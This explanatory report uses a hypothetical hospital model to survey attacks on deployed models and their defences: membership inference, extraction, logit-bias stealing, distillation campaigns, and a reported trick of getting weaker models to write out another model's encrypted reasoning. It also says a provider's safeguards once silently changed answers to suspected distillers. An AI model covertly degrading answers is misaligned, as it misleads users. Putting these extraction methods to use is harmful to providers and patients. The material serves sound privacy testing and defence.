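Repeated passages are much easier to extract, so removing duplicates helps prevent extraction. It also strengthens differential privacy, because the guarantee weakens with each extra copy. If a record appears k times and each copy counts as a separate unit, the effective epsilon is k times as large. VaultGemma's guarantee counts repeated sequences this way, and its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For a sequence that appears four times, an epsilon of 2 becomes 8, and the guarantee no longer limits membership inference at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

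Removing duplicate training data has a mixed record as a defence on its own. It reduced but did not end copying by Stable Diffusion, and it hardly affected membership inference in experiments by Hayes and colleagues.

The hospital would also have to search for repeated passages within notes, because software that compares whole documents would keep two notes about different visits even if staff had copied the same patient history into both. It would then have to decide how much to delete, because it wants the model to learn some repeated text, such as standard treatment advice.

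Measures against overfitting involve smaller trade-offs than differential privacy and should come first. In experiments by Jebreel and colleagues, these measures greatly weakened the LiRA membership inference attack on CIFAR-10 without making the model less accurate. But they provide no guarantee, and better training can make model inversion easier.

### Showing customers less

A provider can protect an already trained model by returning less information. Instead of "pneumonia, 98.2%", the hospital's service could round the figure to the nearest 10% or return only the diagnosis. Rounding badly weakens LiRA, which depends on differences between very high confidences. Probabilities of 96% and 99.9% are far apart on LiRA's scale, at 3.2 and 6.9, but both round to 100%.

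Label-only attacks would still work, because they infer the model's confidence from how much a record can change before the model labels it differently. Restricting the output therefore makes an attack take more work, but doesn't remove the information it relies on.

Limits on logit controls work in a similar way. The attack on a language model's last layer needed both token probabilities and a logit bias. Without the probabilities, an attacker can't read the logits directly, but one who can still set the bias can raise it for one token until that token overtakes the model's first choice. The bias needed is the gap between the two logits. If the gap is between 0 and 40, repeatedly halving the range finds it to within 0.01 in 12 queries. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes about 1.2 million queries per prompt instead of 25,000, which is enough to deter most attackers.

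Hiding the probabilities also hurts honest customers. A doctor would treat "pneumonia, 55%" differently from "pneumonia, 98%", so a service that hid the difference would be less safe. Researchers who check models for leaks or bias also need the probabilities. Rounding to the nearest 10% is probably a reasonable compromise for the hospital, since few doctors would act differently at 78% and 80%.

Providers can also block outputs that match long passages of the training data. This would help against the extraction of novels but would miss a short fact such as "HIV positive" or a passage the model has reworded.

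### Limits, identity checks and detection

A cap on requests stops a competitor from collecting a million answers through one account, but not from collecting a smaller number over several days. If the hospital allowed each clinic 200 cases a day, a competitor could collect 1,000 answers in five days, as many as the *s1* experiment needed.

Large campaigns get around caps by using many accounts. OpenAI disrupted one in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. More than 4,000 users sent about 16,000 requests that matched a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. They averaged roughly four requests each, too few for any reasonable cap to catch.

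Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. After Anthropic's disclosures in February, AI News recommended stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called common routes for abuse. The extra paperwork would fall on students, researchers and small companies, the customers least able to deal with it.

Providers also look for patterns across accounts, such as similar wording, shared payment methods and the timing of requests, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Distillers can disguise these patterns. Anthropic found Moonshot's campaign harder to recognise because it used several types of account.

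Some warning signs of harmful distillation also appear in legitimate use. Semafor reported that OpenAI looks for users who score its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. But a company testing a chatbot has to score answers, and one that can't use real patient records may generate artificial ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that it is difficult to act against harmful distillation without discouraging legitimate use.

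OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Detection therefore catches many accounts, but the weekly figures also show that distillers can keep replacing them.

None of this protects a patient from membership inference, which may take only one query from a real clinic's account.

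### Marking or spoiling the answers

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. If it had watermarked its answers with the green-token method described earlier, it could prompt the suspect model and count the green tokens in the output. This requires long answers, because a one-word diagnosis is too short to carry a watermark. A distiller can also weaken the watermark by having another model reword the answers before training on them.

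A fingerprint is a peculiarity that identifies a model. The hospital could invent five cases that no real patient would present and train its model to answer each with a code chosen at random from 1,000. An unrelated model would have a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of giving all five codes. A match would be strong evidence against someone who had stolen the model's files. The fingerprint is less useful against someone who trained a copy on the model's answers, because the copy would probably learn the codes only if the thief had happened to submit those cases. The signature that Finlayson and colleagues identified in a model's logits has the same limitation, because a copy trained on answers has its own last layer.

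Antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and others proposed in 2025, tries to make the answers bad training material. The provider uses a small stand-in for the thief's model and estimates, for each possible next token, how much training on that token would worsen the stand-in's performance. It then chooses tokens by

score = log p(token) ÷ τ + λ × harm(token)

Here p is the model's usual probability for the token, τ controls how random the choice is, and λ sets how much weight the harm gets. If λ is zero, the model answers normally. If two tokens are almost equally likely, even a small λ makes the model more likely to choose the one that is worse for the stand-in, and a reader may not notice. In tests on mathematics problems, models trained on these answers learned less than models trained on ordinary ones, when the original model was equally accurate in both cases.

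The method depends on the thief's model reacting to the text much as the stand-in does. The thief might also remove some of the harm by rewording the answers or keeping only those whose final result is correct. A high λ makes the answers worse for everybody. The hospital could hardly justify giving doctors explanations it had deliberately made misleading to a model trained on them, even if the final diagnosis was correct.

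### Protecting the reasoning

The leading American companies concentrate on protecting their models' full reasoning, which customers usually see only in summary. But in a long conversation the model needs its earlier reasoning, so the provider sends it encrypted to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request.

This system had a serious weakness. Tom's Hardware reports that in early July 2026, independent researchers gave encrypted reasoning from leading models to weaker models from the same companies, and the weaker models wrote it out in plain text. This worked on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's services without breaking the encryption, because the services decrypted the reasoning themselves. The same attacks no longer worked after the companies had acknowledged the researchers' report. This is outside evidence that the fixes had some effect, but only against the attacks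 that the researchers had reported.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, its service now checks that customers return encrypted reasoning with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, because distillers were editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The rule applies to everyone using the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it again. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read reasoning from newer ones.

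The second part is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. The third is tougher penalties for repeat offenders, including bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation begins.

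In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic also described this as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted, and put the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and KultureGeek notes that nobody has audited them independently. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so a method it hasn't noticed would make the reduction look larger than it is. Distillers may also have moved to another provider instead of stopping, as Zhipu's employees reportedly did.

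OpenAI reported a similar improvement in November. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the average success rate of attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, Asianet Newsable reports a fall from 22.9% to 0.9%. If these were the success rates of each request, a distiller seeking a million pieces of reasoning would need about 111 million requests, up from 4.4 million. OpenAI ran these tests itself, using automated attacks from six models. Its safeguards resemble Anthropic's. For example, the service discards the reasoning that followed an earlier message if a customer changes that message, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*.

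It is less clear how much hiding the reasoning protects a model's abilities, because customers still see its answers and actions. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on another model's programming and security work. The first copy's training data included the exact reasoning, while the second's included only what a customer would see, including summaries. The first generally did better at hacking tasks at first. After further training, it did better only when both could use the most computing power tested, and with less, the second did better. Hiding the reasoning may therefore slow a capable laboratory down without preventing it from learning a great deal.

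These protections create problems for legitimate developers. Many agent programs shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task, and any of these can now cause errors. Anthropic offers replacements for the common cases. Developers can also let the service discard the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that the model may then produce many more tokens, which customers pay for.

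A false-positive rate below 0.1% can still affect many people. Suppose the rate is exactly 0.1% and one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt. Out of a million requests, 100 would be extraction attempts, and the classifier would block about 1,000 legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so a customer may also have to pay for a legitimate request that was blocked.

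Anthropic's earlier safeguards could change Claude Fable 5's answer to a suspected distillation request without the user knowing why. Researchers comparing models could have mistaken this effect for the model's real ability. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised in June and said such requests would visibly switch to an older model.

Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. The hospital couldn't afford a team to investigate networks of fake accounts, but it could limit its service to clinics it has checked and keep the model's full reasoning private.

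### Which defence limits which attack

The hospital would need to combine defences. Its most important choices for protecting patients are which records to train on, whether to remove repeated passages, and whether to use differential privacy with each patient as the protected unit. It must make these choices before the model goes on sale. Restrictions on outputs and accounts mainly protect the hospital's business.

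| Defence | Membership inference | Inversion and training data extraction | Model stealing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Proven limit if epsilon is small | Limits extraction of rare text, but not inversion of a class with many examples | No effect | Fewer facts learned, more false statements, more computing |
| Measures against overfitting | Large reduction in tests, no guarantee | May make inversion easier | No effect | Small |
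| Removing duplicates | Little effect alone | Reduces extraction | No effect | Some useful repetition lost |
| Hiding or rounding probabilities | Makes attacks harder, but label-only attacks still work | Slows inversion, but extraction needs only text | Makes the last-layer attack much more expensive, but copies can still train on answers | Customers can't see how sure the model is |
| Request limits, identity checks and detection across accounts | Little effect on attacks that need one query | Slows attacks that need many queries | Disrupts large campaigns, but can miss small ones | Blocked customers and harder sign-up |
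| Watermarks and fingerprints | No effect | No effect | Can provide evidence after copying | Small changes to answers |
| Antidistillation sampling | No effect | No effect | Makes answers less useful for training | Worse answers for everyone |
| Protected reasoning | No effect | Little effect | Large reduction in extracted reasoning, by the providers' own figures | Broken software, extra tokens and wrongly blocked requests |

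## How can a deployed model be tested for these leaks?

Only someone who knows which records a model trained on can measure how much it leaks about them. A customer who can only send queries can try the attacks, but usually can't count how often they are wrong. The table shows who can run which test.

| Test | Developer who holds all the training data | Deployer who fine-tuned someone else's model | Buyer who can only query |
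|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Yes | For its own fine-tuning records | No, without known members and non-members |
| Planted secrets | Yes, before training | Yes, before fine-tuning | Only in text it supplies for training |
| Audit of a privacy guarantee | Yes | For the fine-tuning stage | No |
| Model inversion | Yes | For its own data | Only for people whose data it already holds |
| Model stealing | Yes | Yes | Possible, but the contract may forbid it |

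The hospital can run all five tests for its own patients' records. For the original model's training data, the hospital needs evidence from the company that trained that model. The clinics need evidence from both the hospital and the company.

### Testing for membership

The hospital has to prepare this test before training. It picks patients at random and keeps all their notes out of the training data, because a model trained on half of someone's notes may also do unusually well on the other half. Picking at random avoids the difference in dates that inflated some results on language models. The hospital can check that the held-out patients and the training patients are alike with a blind baseline, which tries to tell the two groups apart without querying the model.

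After training, the hospital runs the strongest attack it can on both groups and reports the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate. It can set the threshold on a separate batch of held-out patients. To estimate what an outsider could achieve, it should instead set the threshold using only reference models, as Jebreel and colleagues did.

The number of non-members limits how low a false-positive rate the hospital can claim. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives among n non-members is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 non-members, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if the attack wrongly flags none of the 3,000, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. With no false positives, the lowest rate it can claim is roughly 3 divided by the number of non-members, so it needs 300 non-members to claim 1% and 30,000 to claim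 0.01%. If the attack wrongly flags three of the 3,000, the observed rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could be as high as 0.26%.

Suppose the attack also correctly flags 60 of 3,000 members, or 2%. If 1% of the people an attacker might ask about are in the training data, and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, about 17% of the people flagged would be members.

These calculations assume the hospital chose its threshold before seeing the scores. If it tries 20 thresholds and reports the best, it has 20 chances to get a good result by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% allowance for error by 20, which raises the number of non-members needed from 3,000 to about 6,000.

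The records an attack flags change so much between training runs that they are not a reliable list of exposed patients. To find the exposed patients, the hospital would have to compare each patient's results across many models, as Knolle and colleagues did.

### Planting secrets

To test for memorised text, a developer can plant canaries, the random strings that a newspaper might use to prove that someone trained on its articles. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure of how well a model remembers one:

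exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

The rank is the planted string's place among all strings of the same format, from most to least likely.

Suppose the hospital adds "The patient's reference number is", followed by nine random digits, to one of its notes. There are a billion possible numbers, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9. The planted number's exposure is therefore 29.9 if it ranks first and 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 if it ranks 1,000th. A number that wasn't in the training data would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1. Its chance of reaching an exposure of 10 by luck is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

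Scoring a billion numbers takes a long time, so the hospital could score a random sample instead. But with only 1,000 alternatives, it couldn't measure exposures much above 10. Carlini and colleagues fitted a curve to the sampled scores to estimate higher values.

Exposure can reveal memorisation that an ordinary extraction test misses. In one experiment, the planted number ranked first out of a billion, and the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. But the number began with 2, and the model's most likely first digit was 0, so asking the model to finish the sentence would not have revealed it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same comparison on fine-tuned models because it detects slight memorisation even when the generated text shows none.

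The number of repetitions needed for a model to memorise a canary varies widely. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which learned from over a billion word sequences. A canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. A translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences completely memorised a canary that appeared four times. The hospital should therefore plant some canaries once and others 20 times, to imitate patient histories that staff copy from note to note.

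The test can also help a developer choose between training methods. Carlini and colleagues found that models of nearly identical accuracy could differ greatly in how much they memorised. But the developer has to train the test model exactly as it will train the final one. Random digits are also not much like medical notes, so it would be useful to add invented patients with rare diagnoses.

### Auditing a privacy guarantee

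If the hospital used differential privacy, it has calculated an upper limit on epsilon, which caps how much one record can affect the model. That limit holds only if the software adds the right noise and samples the data correctly. To check, an auditor attacks the model to find a lower limit on epsilon. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the software probably has a bug.

The calculation rearranges the formula that links epsilon to membership inference. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives it as

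ε ≥ log[(true-positive rate − δ) ÷ false-positive rate]

The traditional audit measures these rates for one canary over many training runs, some with the canary and some without. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that a single correct detection and no false positives would imply an infinite epsilon, so auditors have to account for chance. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack is right every time. The auditor can be 95% confident that the true-positive rate is at least 99.6% and the false-positive rate is at most 0.37%, which shows only that epsilon is at least 5.6. Hardly anyone can afford to train a large model 2,000 times.

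A method from Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, needs only one model:

1. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. The developer trains the model once, on the chosen canaries and the ordinary data.
3. The auditor scores every canary, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
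4. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

Ignoring delta, differential privacy limits the chance that a guess is right to e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for an epsilon of 1, 88% for 2 and 98% for 4. Suppose an auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right. An auditor whose guesses had an 83.6% chance of being right would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the audit supports an epsilon of at least log(0.836/0.164), or 1.6, with 95% confidence. Taking the 90% at face value would give log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2.

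Steinke and colleagues tested this with 5,000 canaries in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. For models with guaranteed epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they found lower limits on epsilon of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At a guaranteed epsilon of 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

Those results required access to the parameters at every step of training. When the auditor could insert only ordinary images and see only the final model, the limits were looser, and adding more training data loosened them further. An audit of the hospital's model through its customer interface might therefore find very little, even if the model leaked a lot.

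Later work has tried to close the gap between the two limits. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that the traditional audit approaches the true epsilon with enough training runs, but the single-run audit seems to fall short for some algorithms. *UniAud* (2025) proposes a single-run framework meant to strengthen the audit while keeping the model useful.

The largest recent improvement comes from *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Earlier single-run audits turn each score into a guess, so a canary with an extremely high score counts no more than one that barely passes the threshold. Agrawal and colleagues use the scores themselves. At each training step, they measure how far the noisy update moves the model in the direction the canary would push it, and the sum of these measurements is the canary's score. The score is mostly noise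 for a canary left out of the training data, but a canary that was included raises it slightly each time it appears in a batch. The auditor fits a bell curve to each group's scores and calculates epsilon from the difference between the curves, allowing for error in both.

On CIFAR-10 with a guaranteed epsilon of 8, this gave a lower limit of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for the 2023 method and 4.7 for a later refinement of it. It also requires access to the training process, so it is a test for developers.

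Many published audits contain the threshold mistake described above. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) recalculated earlier results in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* and found that uncorrected audits exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave lower bounds that were 5% to 93% smaller. An inflated lower bound can lead an auditor to accuse a developer whose software works correctly. With both older methods in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, auditors normally pick the best number of guesses afterwards, so correcting for this might reduce those methods' figures further.

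### Judging reconstructions

Testing for model inversion takes more judgement, because a face generator can produce a convincing face whether or not the target model leaks anything. The tester needs to try the same method on people outside the training data, since the warfarin attack worked almost as well on them. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) used an image generator to recreate photographs from inside and outside its training set, and the copies of training images were clearly closer to their originals.

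A face recogniser has no label for someone it never trained on, so a tester can't use reconstructions of such people as a control. Instead, the tester can generate control faces without the target model and mix them with the reconstructions. Human judges who don't know which are which then choose the closest match for each face from photographs of five people. Guessing would be right for about 20 of 100 reconstructions, so 28 or more correct matches would be reasonable evidence of a leak.

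Testers need to check an automated judge on failed reconstructions as well as ordinary photographs, because the usual classifiers accepted most of the failures that Ho and colleagues showed them. The risk of a leak remains when people are the judges, however. People accepted between 53% and 61% of the reconstructions from vision-language models that Nguyen and colleagues showed them.

A tester should also try several attacks, because success depends on the image generator, the search method and the computing budget. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) compares four kinds of attack with matched budgets on models that turn images into embeddings. Depending on the attack, 67% to 100% of reconstructions from two face-recognition models passed as the right person, while those from general-purpose models rarely or never did. The agreement between attacks makes the low result for general-purpose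 models more convincing, although face-recognition software, rather than people, judged the matches.

### Estimating the cost of a copy

The hospital can estimate how many answers an attacker would need to steal its model by training copies on increasing numbers of the model's answers. It then measures each copy's fidelity (agreement with the original) on new cases. With 2,000 new cases, it can measure a fidelity of 95% to within about 1 percentage point.

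Suppose copies trained on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 answers have fidelities of 84%, 88% and 91%. Disagreement falls by a quarter with each doubling, from 16% to 12% to 9%. If that continues, a copy trained on 16,000 answers would have about 5% disagreement, or about 95% fidelity.

The cost of the answers depends on their length and the service's prices. Suppose the service charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A case with 800 tokens of notes and a 1,200-token answer would cost 0.4 cents for input and 3 cents for output, or 3.4 cents in total, so 16,000 answers would cost $544. If the hospital charged $2 per case, the same answers would cost $32,000. The competitor would also have to pay for training and find 16,000 realistic cases, and finding the cases could be the hardest part.

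The trend might not continue, because randomness in training can keep fidelity below 95%, as it did with the copies trained on clothing pictures. The hospital also needs a comparison model trained without the original's answers. If that model agrees with the original on 90% of cases, a copy that reaches 95% has gained only 5 points from the stolen answers. Agreement on cases the original gets wrong is especially informative, because two good models can agree on the right answers without one being a copy of the other.

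### Tools and test guides

Free software can run some of these tests. TensorFlow Privacy, a Google library, supports private training and membership tests. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source project that IBM started, includes membership inference, model inversion and model stealing attacks. Jebreel and colleagues have published the code for their evaluation of LiRA. A team should check when a tool was last updated and which attacks it includes, because a model can score low on the simple loss threshold attack and still be vulnerable to LiRA.

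OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, which is separate from its Top 10 lists, has a test for membership inference (AITG-MOD-04) and one for inversion attacks (AITG-MOD-05). According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, version 1.0 came out in November 2025 and covers the application, model, data and infrastructure. OWASP classes the guide as an incubator project, its category for early-stage projects.

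### What a negative result means

If a test finds nothing, the hospital knows only that this attack failed with this access and this budget. A stronger attack might still succeed. *Are Normalizing Flows the Key to Unlocking the Exponential Mechanism?* (2023) ran the single-run audit on models trained in three ways, one of them without privacy protection. The audit found nothing useful in any of them, so its low result for the private models was no evidence that the protection worked.

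A tester can check whether an attack is strong enough to detect leaks by running it on a model that should leak, such as one trained on a canary hundreds of times. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the deployed model is not evidence that the deployed model is safe.

A clinic that asks the hospital for evidence should therefore ask which attacks it tried, with what access and how many reference models, as well as whether the model passed. It should also ask how many members and non-members the test included, how the hospital separated them, when it chose the threshold, and whether the attacks worked on a model known to leak. The results apply only to the version tested, so the clinic should ask for new ones whenever the hospital retrains the model or starts returning more detailed outputs.
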